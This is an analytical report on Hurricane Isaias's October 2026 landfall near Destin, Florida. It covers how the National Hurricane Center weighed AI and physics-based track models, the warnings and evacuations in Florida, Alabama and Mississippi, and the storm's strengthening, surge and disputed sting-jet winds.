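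That shift came with the 10 am forecast. An EconoTimes account written almost three weeks later reports that the NHC moved its track east but left it west of both GDMI and HCCA, the weighted blend of models. It does not say by how many miles. When the models shift, the NHC typically moves its track only part of the way.

The forecasters also said they issued the first watches then because the forecasts on the eastern side of the range had a stronger and faster storm. The timing of a watch depends on when strong winds could first arrive, so it is based on the fastest plausible storm, even if the official track is slower. The AI forecasts could therefore influence when alerts were issued before the official track had fully shifted to match them.

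Sustained winds were 65 mph by the 4 pm advisory. In *Tropical Storm Isaias continues to strengthen, track shifting east*, Lucey (2026) told viewers of a Mississippi television station to expect landfall late on Friday or early on Saturday. The "track shifting east" in the headline could refer to the morning's shift or to a further one that afternoon. According to EconoTimes, the NHC was still giving more weight to GDMI and HCCA at 10 pm.

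Just after the 10 pm advisory, an Air Force Reserve aircraft dropped an instrument package into the south-west part of Isaias. It measured an average wind of 76 knots in the lowest 150 metres of air. Friction slows the wind near the sea, so forecasters usually estimate the surface wind at roughly 85% of such a reading. That gives about 74 mph, the threshold for a hurricane. The National Hurricane Center upgraded Isaias to a hurricane at 10:30 pm, based on this measurement.

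### Thursday morning: the reasons in discussion 7

At 4 am on Thursday 8 October, about 40 hours before landfall, the physics-based tracks were still west of the AI tracks, and the gap had not narrowed. The latest model runs had barely changed from the previous set, and the official track had also barely moved.

Isaias had travelled about 205 miles in the 24 hours since it was named, mostly eastward, but its centre was still directly south of Baton Rouge, Louisiana. If it had turned due north then, it would have come ashore in Louisiana. To reach Alabama, it had to move more than 200 miles further east while it turned.

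The table shows the official forecast through that turn. The times and positions come from discussion 7, and the directions and speeds are calculated from successive positions.

| Central time | Forecast position | Direction since previous position | Average speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 4 am (observed) | 23.3°N, 91.2°W | | |
| Thursday, 1 pm | 24.2°N, 90.0°W | North-east | 11 |
| Friday, 1 am | 25.9°N, 88.6°W | North-east | 12 |
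| Friday, 1 pm | 28.4°N, 87.6°W | North-north-east | 15 |
| Saturday, 1 am | 31.0°N, 87.6°W (inland) | North | 15 |
| Saturday, 1 pm | 33.7°N, 88.5°W (inland) | North-north-west | 16 |

A straight line between the Friday afternoon and Saturday morning positions crosses the coast near Orange Beach, Alabama, about 60 miles west of Destin. The forecast forward speed rises by almost half between Thursday and Friday, as the ridge and the trough begin to steer the storm. Landfall would shift to a different hour if the forecast mistimed this acceleration, or to a different town if it mistimed the turn.

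Papin said he leaned on GDMI and HCCA because they "have been our best performing track guidance this year". He used the ridge and the trough to explain why Isaias would turn, but gave no physical reason to trust the AI models' forecast of the turn over the others'.

A model that has had the smallest errors all season will probably have a smaller error than other models in the next storm too. But that record came mostly from Pacific storms, where the steering winds are different, and GDMI and HCCA were not necessarily independent evidence for an eastern track.

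By Thursday morning there was a second argument for the AI forecasts' eastern tracks, which does not appear in the discussion. The sustained winds had doubled in a day to 80 mph despite the shear. Airborne radar showed that the circulation still tilted with height, but less than on the previous day's flight. The storm was therefore already becoming strong and upright, as the AI forecasts had predicted. If that strength was part of the reason for their eastern tracks, the tracks were now more believable. This was not proof, because a model can predict a storm's strength correctly and still get its track wrong.

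The official intensity forecast was also near the top of the models' range, close to HCCA and GDMI. So the NHC was favouring the same two sources for both track and intensity, and an error in their predictions of Isaias's strength could have made both parts of the official forecast wrong.

The area named in public forecasts narrowed between Tuesday and Thursday. On Tuesday, the western end of the possible landfall range was New Orleans. By Thursday morning, strong winds and dangerous surge were expected in the Florida Panhandle, southern Alabama and southern Mississippi, Duggins (2026) reported in *Isaias gaining punch as it heads toward Mobile, the Eastern Shore, Mississippi*. The NHC had not entirely ruled out a threat farther west, since its surge warning still began at the mouth of the Mississippi, in Louisiana.

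### The radar outage

On 5 October, while the disturbance was forming, Truchelut wrote that every weather radar feed from southern Alabama, south Georgia and north Florida was down, and that nobody had given a date for restoring the data service. The area included most of the coast where the AI models would soon predict landfall.

The cause was probably a failure in the communications network rather than in the radars. A radar can keep scanning during such a failure, but its images don't reach anyone outside. Gerard (2026), a retired National Weather Service meteorologist, refers to a "prolonged comms outage along the Gulf Coast just before Isaias" in *Ohio Valley NWS office suffers another comms failure*, which is about a similar failure on 17 October at the office in Wilmington, Ohio. That office could not send forecasts or pass on data from three airport radars, and an office in Kentucky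 had to take over its work.

The Weather Service had been having similar trouble for months. A nationwide failure in early August kept some warnings from going out properly during severe storms. Another, on 5 September, lasted more than 90 minutes and left the office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, unable to send warnings, as Gerard reported in *NWS suffers another nationwide comms outage during active thunderstorms* (2026). It is unclear whether the same fault caused the Gulf Coast outage in October, or what day that outage ended. Gerard's phrase "just before Isaias" suggests that the feeds were back before the hurricane reached the coast.

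The outage probably had little effect on the track forecast. A coastal radar detects rain out to about 285 miles. On Tuesday the depression was about 630 miles from the mouth of the Mississippi and farther from the radars that were down. At 4 am on Thursday the centre was still over 500 miles from Mobile, and on the official track it would not come within range of the Mobile radar until early on Friday. Until then forecasters depended on satellites and aircraft. The National Hurricane Center's discussion 7 uses data from both Air Force Reserve and NOAA flights and does not mention missing data.

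An indirect effect is harder to rule out. Some models use coastal radar data in their starting conditions, and a communications failure can delay readings from weather balloons, which help to locate features such as the trough along the northern Gulf Coast. But the disagreement persisted through many new runs, and it was between AI models and physics-based ones. Missing observations would more likely have made both groups less accurate, since the leading AI models start from an analysis that a physics-based system produces.

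## 7 to 9 October: warnings, evacuation orders and preparation

Florida's government began preparing before any part of the US coast was under an alert. On the evening of Tuesday 6 October, a few hours after the first advisory on what was still a tropical depression, Governor Ron DeSantis declared a state of emergency for 25 counties, as Roher and Urban reported in *DeSantis issues a State of Emergency for the panhandle as Isaias forms* (2026). A declaration lets the governor call up the National Guard and suspend rules that would slow the response, and it activates Florida's ban on price gouging. Landfall was three days away and could still have come anywhere from New Orleans to Panama City Beach.

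### Watches on Wednesday morning, warnings by Wednesday night

The NHC issued its first watches for Isaias at 10 am Central time on Wednesday 7 October, 18 hours after the first advisory. The storm had 45 mph winds and was 540 miles from the mouth of the Mississippi. At 10 pm, when the winds had reached 70 mph, the NHC replaced nearly all the watches with warnings. The limits in the table come from the NHC's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026) and *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 6* (2026).

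| Alert | Watch, Wednesday 10 am | Warning, Wednesday 10 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida | Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the Bay/Gulf county line, Florida |
| Storm surge | Mouth of the Mississippi to Yankeetown, Florida | Mouth of the Mississippi to the Steinhatchee River, Florida |
| Tropical storm (western part) | Jefferson/Plaquemines parish line, Louisiana, to Bay St. Louis | Jefferson/Plaquemines parish line to Ocean Springs |
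| Tropical storm (eastern part) | Indian Pass to the Aucilla River, Florida | Bay/Gulf county line to the Aucilla River |

The hurricane warning covered about 210 miles of coast, measured in a straight line, compared with about 250 for the watch. Most of the reduction was at the western end, where Gulfport and Biloxi went from a hurricane watch to a tropical storm warning but remained under the surge warning. At the eastern end, the hurricane warning stopped just past Mexico Beach. Destin was about 140 miles from the western end and 65 from the eastern end.

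The surge alerts reached much farther east, to the Steinhatchee River, nearly 200 miles from Destin on the shallow coast where the Panhandle curves into the Florida peninsula. The wind there would blow onshore wherever the storm crossed the northern Gulf Coast.

On Wednesday morning the NHC said that tropical-storm-force winds could begin around midday on Friday. The NHC counts lead times to the expected start of these winds, so the watches came 50 hours ahead and the warnings 38 hours ahead, each two hours more than the standard 48 and 36. Isaias made landfall at about 8:30 pm on Friday, 58.5 hours after the watches and 46.5 hours after the warnings.

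The two-hour margin is based on a forecast arrival time, but the actual time varied along the coast. If 39 mph winds reached an exposed beach at 9 am on Friday, for example, the warning there came 35 hours ahead, slightly under the standard. Ynetnews reported rain on parts of the coast that morning and tropical storm conditions spreading as the hurricane approached, which is reasonably consistent with the NHC's estimate.

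The midday estimate was also cautious. On Wednesday morning, tropical-storm-force winds extended only 45 miles from the centre. If the storm stayed that size and approached at 15 mph, those winds would reach the coast three hours before the centre. The NHC expected the centre to cross the coast late on Friday or early on Saturday, so it must have allowed for a larger storm, a faster one, or both.

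With the first watches, the NHC forecast a surge of 5 to 7 feet for Mobile Bay and the coast from Ocean Springs to Indian Pass. This was the height the water could reach somewhere along that stretch if the surge peaked at high tide. Because the NHC gave one range for more than 200 miles of coast, Destin had the same surge forecast as Gulf Shores and Pensacola from the start, although the official track pointed farther west. By Friday the forecast had risen to as much as 9 feet in places.

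The hurricane and surge warnings were unchanged at 4 am on Thursday. By then the National Hurricane Center was advising people in the surge warning area to evacuate if local officials told them to, and people in the hurricane warning area to prepare for long power cuts.

### Evacuation orders in Florida

Soon after 3 pm Central time on Thursday 8 October, Wood reported in *Officials have ordered evacuations along the Gulf coast in seven counties* (2026) that DeSantis had said people were already leaving low-lying areas. The orders had been issued by then, at least 29 hours before landfall and about 21 hours before strong winds could begin.

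ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026) names the seven counties, which are, from west to east, Escambia, Santa Rosa, Okaloosa, Walton, Bay, Gulf and Franklin. They cover the Florida coast from the Alabama border to beyond Apalachicola. Destin is in Okaloosa. ABC News attributes all the orders to DeSantis, but Escambia County issued its own, as Florida counties usually do.

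Gulf and Franklin counties were outside the hurricane warning but inside the surge warning. Their evacuation orders are good evidence that officials were following the usual rule of evacuating people because of water rather than wind. DeSantis gave the same message in his Friday update, according to the headline of Action News Jax's *DeSantis gives update ahead of Isaias landfall* (2026).

Florida divides its coast into lettered evacuation zones, with zone A the most exposed to surge. Reynolds (2026), in *Evacuation Order Issued For Escambia Zones A&B, All Mobile Homes, Low-Lying Areas*, reported that Escambia County ordered everyone out of zones A and B, which include Perdido Key, Innerarity Point and Pensacola Beach. Because surge can travel up a river, the zones follow the Escambia and Perdido rivers inland as far as Molino, about 20 miles north of Pensacola. The order also covered everyone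 in a mobile home, whatever their zone, because mobile homes give poor protection from even a moderate hurricane's winds.

The county advised people to travel "tens of miles, not hundreds". A friend's house outside the evacuation zone was far enough. Short trips keep the main roads clearer and are safer when the landfall point is uncertain. On Thursday morning, the official track pointed to Orange Beach. A family that drove 60 miles east along the coast from there would have ended up near Destin, where Isaias made landfall.

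The county opened two shelters at 3 pm on Thursday for people with nowhere else to go, and offered free buses to them. The general shelter was the Pensacola Bay Center, an arena with its ice rink still in place, so people needed to bring jackets and blankets. It had no cots and no room for people's own. The second shelter was for people with special medical needs, who had to register in advance and bring a 30-day supply of medicine and backup power for any essential equipment. By Friday, shelters were open across the region, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Evacuations and Shelters Open Across Northwest Florida as Isaias Approaches* (2026).

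The local news site that published Reynolds's article also reported that football games in the county had moved to Thursday night. Another headline was about an effort in Century, a town in the far north of the county, to get homeless people to safety.

Escambia also warned residents that police, ambulances and fire crews might not be able to reach them once sustained winds reached 39 mph or water covered the roads. On Friday night some Panhandle counties suspended emergency response because conditions were too dangerous, the Associated Press reported in *Isaias makes landfall as hurricane, hammering US Gulf Coast with powerful winds* (2026). By then DeSantis was telling people to stay off the roads.

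Before landfall, state agencies positioned boats, high-water vehicles and aircraft in the area for rescues. Action News Jax reported on Friday that 5,000 members of the Florida National Guard were due to be fully deployed by the time the storm arrived. DeSantis said that more than 300 highway patrol troopers were ready and that the health department was preparing more than 100 ambulances to move patients.

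### Alabama and Mississippi

Alabama was under a state of emergency by early Thursday, according to the Associated Press' *Hurricane Isaias approaches Gulf Coast, prompting evacuations* (2026). Later that day, Governor Kay Ivey ordered tourists and other non-residents to leave Dauphin Island in Mobile County and the Baldwin County coast, including Gulf Shores and Orange Beach. According to ABC News, the order covered all visitors in Baldwin County, but Everett's *Hurricane Isaias kills two in Alabama* (2026) refers to parts of both counties.

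Ivey's order did not apply to permanent residents. Visitors are easier to move, since they have no house to board up and can often go home. Getting them out early also leaves more room on the roads if residents need to leave later.

On Thursday morning, the official track crossed the coast near Orange Beach, one of the towns Ivey ordered visitors to leave. Had she waited for a more certain track, visitors might have had to leave on Friday in worsening weather. Everett reports that a late eastward shift spared Alabama's beaches a direct hit, and Ivey lifted the order after the storm. The order may look unnecessary in hindsight, but acting early mainly meant a lost weekend for visitors and the businesses that serve them.

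Mississippi's preparations were more tentative. Harrison County, which includes Gulfport and Biloxi, held its first emergency planning meeting for Isaias on Wednesday afternoon, as Ganier reported in *Counties prepare for possible impacts from Isaias* (2026). The area was under a hurricane watch at the time, but by that night it was under only a tropical storm warning.

Ocean Springs, just east of Biloxi, was at the western end of the hurricane warning. The city declared a state of emergency so that it could respond if conditions got worse, but its downtown was open as normal on Thursday for Cruisin' the Coast, a classic-car festival with a dance planned for Friday night, according to Ellis (2026), in *City of Ocean Springs preparing for Hurricane Isaias*. On the official track, the centre would pass about 75 miles to the east, which lowered the risk by putting Ocean Springs on the weaker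 side of the storm.

### How people responded

Many people left the evacuation zones, but others stayed. Ynetnews reported videos of heavy traffic on roads out of the threatened area. It also reported that residents who had stayed were hurrying to finish their preparations. In Navarre Beach, a barrier-island community about 20 miles west of Destin, some homeowners were obeying evacuation orders early on Friday and others planned to stay, according to WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026).

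Photographs published by ABC News show workers boarding up a shop and a man filling a fuel can in Pensacola Beach on Friday, a day after the evacuation order there. Eric Gilmore, Escambia's public safety director, was warning residents that their time to prepare was "coming to an end very fast".

Traffic jams and interviews are not enough to work out what share of people followed the evacuation orders. A traffic jam shows that many people left at the same time, but not how many stayed home, and interviews in one beach town are little guide to what people in mobile homes 20 miles inland did. A proper estimate would require a survey of households in the evacuation zones or anonymous phone-location data.

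### Did the AI forecasts change what officials did?

The clearest link between the forecasts and the warnings is the timing of the first watches. According to EconoTimes, a second-hand source, the NHC tied that timing to the stronger, faster storm in the eastern forecasts. This explanation fits the cautious estimate of when strong winds would arrive. The watches came 50 hours before midday on Friday. Waiting for the next full advisory, at 4 pm, would have reduced that to 44 hours, and waiting until 10 pm would have reduced it to 38. The faster forecasts may therefore have brought the watches forward by 6 to 12 hours.

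There is less evidence that the AI forecasts directly influenced governors or county officials. ABC News quotes Ivey, DeSantis and two Escambia officials, none of whom mentions a model in those remarks. Ivey said the right approach was "Hope for the best. Prepare for the worst", which suggests planning for a range of outcomes rather than one predicted track. Emergency managers usually work from the NHC's alerts and briefings by their local weather office. If DeepMind's model influenced them, it probably did so through those sources, since the official track had moved towards GDMI and HCCA.

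Seven Florida counties were under evacuation orders while a car festival in Mississippi stayed open, which fits a forecast track to the east. But the track doesn't explain why Ivey's order in Alabama covered only visitors, since Mobile Bay had the same 5-to-7-foot surge forecast as Pensacola. Florida and Alabama may have different rules and habits for ordering evacuations.

Some of the evidence also suggests a smaller effect. DeSantis declared a state of emergency on Tuesday evening, before the first watches were issued and before the NHC shifted its forecast east on Wednesday. DeepMind's forecasts were already public, so his advisers may have seen them. But Panama City Beach was among the possible landfall points, so Florida had enough reason to act without them.

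The public forecasts also remained broad. Late on Wednesday, *Isaias strengthens into the first hurricane of the Atlantic season* (Associated Press, 2026) reported a likely landfall anywhere between the Mississippi coast and the Florida Panhandle. On Thursday evening, about 24 hours before landfall, *Isaias heads for a landfall Friday night* (The Eyewall, 2026) still gave a range from Mobile to Fort Walton Beach. Destin is just outside that range, about seven miles east of Fort Walton Beach. Residents who waited for a forecast to name their town would have been unprepared, although the hurricane warning had covered Destin since Wednesday night.

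The alerts also covered some of the areas threatened in the western forecasts. According to Meszaros, physics-based models at first pointed to south-eastern Louisiana. That area was under tropical storm and storm surge warnings but not a hurricane warning. The hurricane warning included the eastern end of the Mississippi coast.

Favouring the AI forecasts carried a risk for Mississippi. If the storm had struck south-eastern Louisiana, Gulfport, Biloxi and Ocean Springs would have been on its stronger side, with shallow water offshore. The surge warning gave people in these cities some protection if the forecasts were wrong, but the forecast surge for Gulfport and Biloxi was only 3 to 5 feet. A direct threat would probably have needed earlier and much firmer preparation than a first planning meeting on Wednesday.

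*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes work by HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina, that found three distinct groups of models, so the NHC wasn't choosing between two uniform groups, "AI" and "physics". Its forecasters favoured GDMI and HCCA in particular, and a general preference for AI models might have led to a different forecast.

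### What a later, more western forecast would have meant for Destin

Suppose the NHC had ignored DeepMind's model and forecast a landfall farther west and a day later. What follows is inference, and the one-day delay is a round figure for how much later the forecast might have put landfall.

A different landfall point would first have changed the area under the hurricane warning. The actual warning extended about 130 miles east of the official landfall point near Orange Beach. The table applies the same eastward extent to other landfall points, with distances measured east to west.

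| Forecast landfall | Where the hurricane warning would end | Destin |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Beach (official track, Thursday 4 am) | Bay/Gulf county line | Inside by about 65 miles |
| Entrance to Mobile Bay | Panama City Beach | Inside by about 40 miles |
| Biloxi | Just west of Fort Walton Beach | Outside by about 10 miles |
| Mouth of the Mississippi | Just east of Pensacola | Outside by about 30 miles |

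The official track was already near Mobile before Wednesday's shift east, so Destin would probably have had a hurricane warning even without that shift. It would have gone without one only if the NHC had largely accepted the western forecasts. Even then, forecasters might have extended the warning farther east because the models' forecasts differed.

The surge warning was less sensitive to the landfall point. If landfall had moved west to the mouth of the Mississippi and the warning had moved the same distance, it would still have extended past Destin. Evacuation zones depend mainly on surge, so Okaloosa County would still have had a reason to order evacuations. But the forecast surge for Destin would probably have been lower, and officials might have evacuated a smaller area.

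The delay could have done more harm. With every forecast time 24 hours later, the standard lead times would have put the watch at about 10 am on Thursday, 34.5 hours before the actual landfall, and the warning at about 10 pm, 22.5 hours before landfall. The warning would have come only 14 hours before strong winds could begin, at midday on Friday.

An evacuation depends even more on the expected arrival time, because officials count backwards from it. If clearing the threatened part of the county took 15 hours (a hypothetical figure), officials would have to give the order by 9 pm on Thursday to finish by midday on Friday. If they expected strong winds at midday on Saturday instead, they would think they had until 9 pm on Friday, half an hour after the hurricane actually came ashore.

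Officials would almost certainly have noticed the error before then, because aircraft were measuring the storm's position and strength and each new set of model runs started from more recent observations. The full 24 hours would have been lost only if the NHC had also completely ignored the faster forecasts when it timed its alerts. But the physics-based and AI tracks were still just as far apart at 4 am on Thursday, so a western forecast could have lasted at least until then. Destin would most likely have lost part of Thursday, the last full day to board up windows and leave before the weather turned.

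## 8 to 10 October: strengthening, landfall near Destin and the passage inland

Isaias became a Category 3 hurricane on the morning of Friday 9 October and weakened to Category 2 before it reached Destin that evening. By early Saturday it was post-tropical, meaning it no longer had a tropical storm's warm centre ringed by thunderstorms.

The table shows Isaias's strength over those two days. The Category 1 entry comes from WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall in Florida Panhandle* (2026), and the 65 mph entry comes from Morales's *Isaias Transitions to Post-Tropical Cyclone with 65 mph Winds* (2026). Thursday's pressure comes from The Eyewall, and the other figures come from NHC bulletins.

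| Central time | Sustained wind (mph) | Central pressure (millibars) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, early morning | 80 | 975 | Category 1 |
| Friday, 7:20 am | 120 | 959 | Category 3 |
| Friday, 8:30 pm (landfall) | 105 | 971 | Category 2 |
| Friday, about 10 pm | 74–95 | | Category 1 |
| Saturday, about 2 am | 65 | | Post-tropical |
| Saturday, 4 am | 35 | 1,002 | Post-tropical |

### How Isaias strengthened despite the shear

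Wind shear of about 20 knots (23 mph) was tilting the storm on Thursday morning. Shear that strong often stops a storm from strengthening, but the sea surface was 30°C (86°F) and the surrounding air was moist to a great height, so any air the shear pushed into the storm weakened it less. The National Hurricane Center expected the shear to stay about the same for another 24 hours.

The hurricane's weak point was its eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around the calm centre. Aircraft crews found one on some passes but not on others, which suggests that wind shear repeatedly broke the ring and new thunderstorms closed it again. A complete ring releases its heat close to the centre, where it lowers the pressure most effectively, and keeps drier air out.

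Isaias's sustained winds rose from 40 to 80 mph between early Wednesday and early Thursday, fast enough to count as rapid intensification. They rose another 40 mph over the next 27 hours, almost the same pace. Yonge and Duggins (2026) reported in *Forecast course for Hurricane Isaias takes a jog to the east* that Isaias was a Category 2 hurricane by Thursday evening.

Isaias probably strengthened in part because of the deep warm water beneath it. Lowry (2026), in *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast*, reported that the storm was passing directly over a warm eddy on Friday morning. These eddies are large rings of water, with an unusually deep warm layer, that sometimes break off from the Loop Current and drift away. The Loop Current carries warm Caribbean water into the Gulf past the Yucatán and out past southern Florida. A hurricane's winds stir the sea and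 ordinarily bring up colder water, which reduces the storm's supply of heat, but over a warm eddy the water that comes up is also warm.

The shear was also less disruptive than its strength suggested. Lanza (2026), in *Isaias, now a major hurricane, will approach the western Florida Panhandle tonight*, wrote that the core had been sheltered from the disruptive winds around it for about 12 hours. Part of the reason is feedback. A stronger, more upright vortex is harder to tilt, so a storm that survives a day of moderate shear is better able to survive another.

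The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) for 7:20 am on Friday put the sustained winds at 120 mph, which made Isaias the first major hurricane of the season. An instrument package that an Air Force Reserve aircraft dropped into the centre recorded a pressure of 959 millibars, 16 lower than a day earlier. The storm was about 240 miles south of Pensacola and moving north-north-east at 15 mph.

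### Why it weakened before the coast

The trough that was turning Isaias northward also brought the wind shear that weakened it. On Thursday morning, the NHC forecast that shear would increase to 40–50 knots (46–58 mph) in the last 12 to 24 hours before landfall, at least double what it had been. Shear that strong can tilt even a major hurricane so far that its central pressure begins to rise.

On Friday morning, Lanza expected Isaias's core to resist the shear for another six to eight hours, by which time the storm would be 100 to 150 miles from the Panhandle. At the speed it was moving, that left roughly five to eight hours of hostile conditions before it reached the coast. He still warned people from Gulf Shores to Panama City to prepare for a major hurricane.

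Between the morning flight and landfall, the winds dropped by 15 mph and the central pressure rose by 12 millibars. Isaias had probably also moved off the warm eddy by then, though the effect of leaving it is hard to separate from that of the shear. The gap between forecast and outcome was much larger than the 15 mph drop suggests, because some models had the storm still strengthening on Friday. One version of HAFS, NOAA's high-resolution hurricane model, had predicted 140 mph winds for early that afternoon.

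WPTF's *El Niño's storm-killer winds and climate's warming waters in fight* (2026) linked the shear to the very strong El Niño, which is a plausible background factor. The immediate cause was a dip in the jet stream that arrived on Friday. Similar troughs cross the Gulf Coast in most autumns, with or without El Niño.

### The late shift east

On Thursday morning the official track still turned due north at longitude 87.6°W, towards Orange Beach. By that evening, according to Yonge and Duggins, the forecast landfall had moved to the Alabama–Florida border, only about five miles from Orange Beach. On Friday morning Lanza described the western Panhandle as the likely target and showed Google forecasts with landfalls from Gulf Shores to Destin.

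The storm's positions show how the rest of the shift happened. At 7:20 am on Friday, Isaias was at 87.6°W, about 230 miles from the coast and about 35 miles east of where Thursday morning's forecast track would have had it at that latitude. A turn due north at that point would have taken it to Orange Beach. Instead, it moved on average about 16 degrees east of north over the next 13 hours, which carried it about 65 miles farther east, to Destin.

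The late shift that Everett credits with sparing Alabama's beaches left Gulf Shores and Orange Beach 60 to 70 miles west of the centre, where the wind blew offshore. On Friday morning the NHC had already adjusted its surge forecast to match, raising it near and east of the expected landfall and lowering it for Mobile Bay and the Alabama coast.

### The landfall bulletin and its units

The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) for 8:30 pm on Friday placed the landfall at 30.4°N, 86.5°W, about 40 miles east of Pensacola and 50 miles west-north-west of Panama City. Sustained winds were 105 mph and the estimated central pressure was 971 millibars. The storm was moving at 19 mph, 10 degrees east of due north. WSB-TV in Atlanta gives the time as 9:30 pm because Georgia is on Eastern time.

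Forecasters located the centre with Doppler radar, so they were again receiving at least some of the radar data from this coast after the outage at the start of the week.

Metric reports of the storm give its landfall wind as either 165 or 169 km/h. Both describe the same estimate. The NHC works in knots, in steps of five, and its tables pair 90 knots with 105 mph:

- 90 knots is 103.6 mph, which the NHC rounds to the nearest five, giving 105 mph.
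- 90 knots is 166.7 km/h, which it rounds in the same way, giving 165 km/h.
- 105 mph is 169.0 km/h, which is what anyone gets by converting the rounded mph figure.

The official metric figure is 165 km/h, which is also slightly closer to the original 90 knots. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because an estimate made in steps of five knots could easily be off by more than 4 km/h.

### The surge and the nine-foot figure

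A tide gauge at Panama City Beach recorded water 5.6 feet above mean higher high water, the average height of each day's highest tide, shortly before the landfall bulletin. Ground at that level normally stays dry or nearly dry, so the reading is also a rough estimate of how deep the water stood on the lowest land nearby.

The figure of nine feet was the top of a forecast range. On Friday morning the NHC predicted a peak storm surge of 6 to 9 feet between the Alabama border and Grayton Beach, about 20 miles east of Destin.

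*Hurricane Isaias Trashed Florida Panhandle, Wind, Storm Surge Damage Widespread* (2026), a post on the Vermont weather blog Matt's Weather Rapport, put the surge at about five feet, a little below the forecast. That may be right, but the Panama City Beach gauge can't confirm it because it is nearly 20 miles beyond Grayton Beach, outside the stretch where the NHC expected 6 to 9 feet. The gauge's 5.6-foot reading was also taken around the time of landfall, and the water may have risen further afterwards.

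The Panama City Beach gauge is still informative because it was about 40 miles to the right of the centre, and the highest surge usually comes some distance to that side. A peak of six or seven feet somewhere between Panama City Beach and Destin would fit the reading. A nine-foot peak would need better evidence, such as high-water marks, the lines of mud and debris that a flood leaves on walls. Survey teams measure these marks after a hurricane, and the NHC uses them in its final report, which usually takes months.

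The blog also suggests that the surge was smaller because Isaias arrived a couple of hours before high tide. This can explain only a little of the reduction, because the tidal range on this coast is normally little more than a foot.

### The strongest gusts, on the "weaker" side

The strongest reported gusts were west of the centre, on the side where a northward-moving hurricane's winds are usually weaker. The figures for Santa Rosa Sound and Pensacola come from the landfall bulletin, and Matt's Weather Rapport lists the others.

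| Place | Peak gust (mph) | Sustained wind (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Jay | 118 | |
| Oriole Beach | 117 | |
| Santa Rosa Sound | 116 | 91 |
| Milton | 114 | |
| Near Pensacola | 100 | 63 |

Gusts don't affect a storm's category, and no station in the table recorded a sustained wind of 105 mph. This is normal because the strongest winds usually don't pass over an instrument.

The station near Santa Rosa Sound recorded 91 mph winds on the western side, which was oddly high compared with a rough calculation. If the 105 mph winds were on the eastern side, as usual, and included the full forward speed of 19 mph, the circulation alone would be 86 mph and the western side would get 86 minus 19, or 67 mph. If only half of the forward speed counted, the western side would get 86 mph.

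Jay had the highest gust on the list, which is even stranger because it is about 40 miles inland, near the Alabama border. Friction with trees and buildings normally weakens the wind well before it gets that far.

Bestor (2026) reported in *Local meteorologist talks about Isaias' destruction* that the most destructive winds were about an hour from the landfall point, in Santa Rosa County, which includes Jay, Milton and Oriole Beach. Three days before landfall, Lanza had expected dry air to weaken the half of the storm that passed over the county, but the dry air may have strengthened the wind instead.

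### Was it a sting jet?

Alabama's Emergency Management Agency blamed the worst damage in the state on a "sting jet" that brought down trees across south-west Alabama, Everett reported. A sting jet is a narrow stream of air that descends from a few miles up and hits the ground as a short burst of very strong wind. Meteorologists know sting jets mainly from winter storms in north-west Europe, and the best-known example occurred in the storm that struck southern England in October 1987.

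The burst of wind begins where dry air meets the edge of a storm's cloud. Rain and ice evaporate into the dry air, taking up heat and cooling it. The cooled air is denser than the air around it, so it sinks. The wind a few miles up is often much faster than near the surface because friction with the ground doesn't slow it, and the sinking air keeps much of that speed. The burst usually lasts a few hours at most and covers a strip some tens of miles wide.

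Matt's Weather Rapport, citing USA Today, gives much the same account of Isaias, in which drier air ran into the hurricane's sharp western edge and evaporation cooled air that then rushed down onto these towns. This is consistent with Isaias merging with a trough to its west, which is how a hurricane starts to turn into the kind of storm that produces sting jets. It also fits with the gusts being strongest on the side where the dry air was arriving. Air from above would also have lost little speed to the trees between the coast and Jay.

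But strong wind in an unexpected place is not enough to identify a sting jet. Thunderstorms can also produce descending bursts of cold air, over a smaller area. The trough could have strengthened the wind without any air descending, because a storm's winds are stronger where the pressure changes more sharply over a given distance, and an approaching weather system can sharpen that change on one side. The NHC had warned on Thursday that the wind field might become broader and more lopsided as the trough captured the storm.

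The storm's central pressure is another reason to doubt that a sting jet formed. Classic sting jets form in storms whose central pressure is falling fast, but the pressure at the centre of Isaias had been rising since the morning. This isn't decisive, because few people have studied sting jets in hurricanes that are changing type, and such jets may not follow the European pattern.

By late October, meteorologists had not agreed on whether a sting jet caused Isaias's strong winds. *Rare 'sting jet' unleashes 117 mph winds as Hurricane Isaias pummels Florida* (Koya, 2026) treated one as the cause about a day after landfall, before anyone could have done a proper analysis. Jamie Rhome, the NHC's deputy director, stopped short of confirming a sting jet in an interview with the television meteorologist Allen Strum, according to Cedar News' *'sting jet' during Hurricane Isaias Confirmed by National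 Hurricane Center won't* (2026). The garbled headline could easily mislead readers into thinking he had confirmed it. On 23 October, *Isaias and the mysterious sting jet* (Hudson, 2026) still presented the matter as an open question.

Doppler radar data could help to establish whether a sting jet caused the western winds, because they can show whether a stream of fast air sloped down towards Santa Rosa County. Records from weather stations there could also help, since air from a sting jet should be noticeably drier than the air it replaces. Researchers can also simulate the storm on a fine grid and trace the air in the gusts backwards to see whether it came from above. Until someone does this work, a sting jet is a reasonable hypothesis, but the cause of the winds is much less certain than the readings themselves.

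### Across Alabama

Isaias weakened quickly over land, dropping to Category 1 within about an hour and 40 minutes of landfall. By about 2 am on Saturday it was post-tropical, a term that describes a storm's structure rather than its strength, and it still had 65 mph winds.

At 4 am the storm was centred about 25 miles from Montgomery, Alabama, with sustained winds of 35 mph. The National Hurricane Center lifted all remaining surge and tropical storm warnings in its last advisory on the storm, *Post-Tropical Cyclone Isaias Advisory Number 15* (2026), and handed over to the Weather Prediction Center, the government office that tracks rain from storms inland.

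By 4 am the centre had travelled about 110 miles north since landfall and was at the same longitude as at Destin. The NHC had expected the trough to pull it somewhat to the west by then, towards Mississippi. Koya reported that later on Saturday the centre was near Birmingham and moving north-east.

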